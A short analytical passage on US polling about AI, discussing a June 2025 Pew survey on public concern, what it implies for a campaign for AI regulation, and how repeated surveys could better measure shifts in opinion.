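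From 9 to 15 June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned, about the same as the 52% in 2023, and 10% were more excited.

These answers show that the public campaign did not have to create a majority for regulation. Its harder task was to make voters care enough about AI that politicians would act. The answers do not show support for any particular bill, because a person can want safety rules without wanting a 90-day wait between models. Worry about AI in daily life may also have more to do with jobs or misinformation than with superintelligence.

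Warner said in September that worries about AI were at a "tipping point for Americans", but he was trying to pass a bill at the time. Repeating the Gallup and Pew questions with the same wording would give better evidence. With samples of this size, a change of one or two points could easily be chance. Even a larger rise in concern could have come from the July break-in or fears about jobs, so pollsters would also need to ask people what they had heard about the disputes and whether AI had affected their vote.
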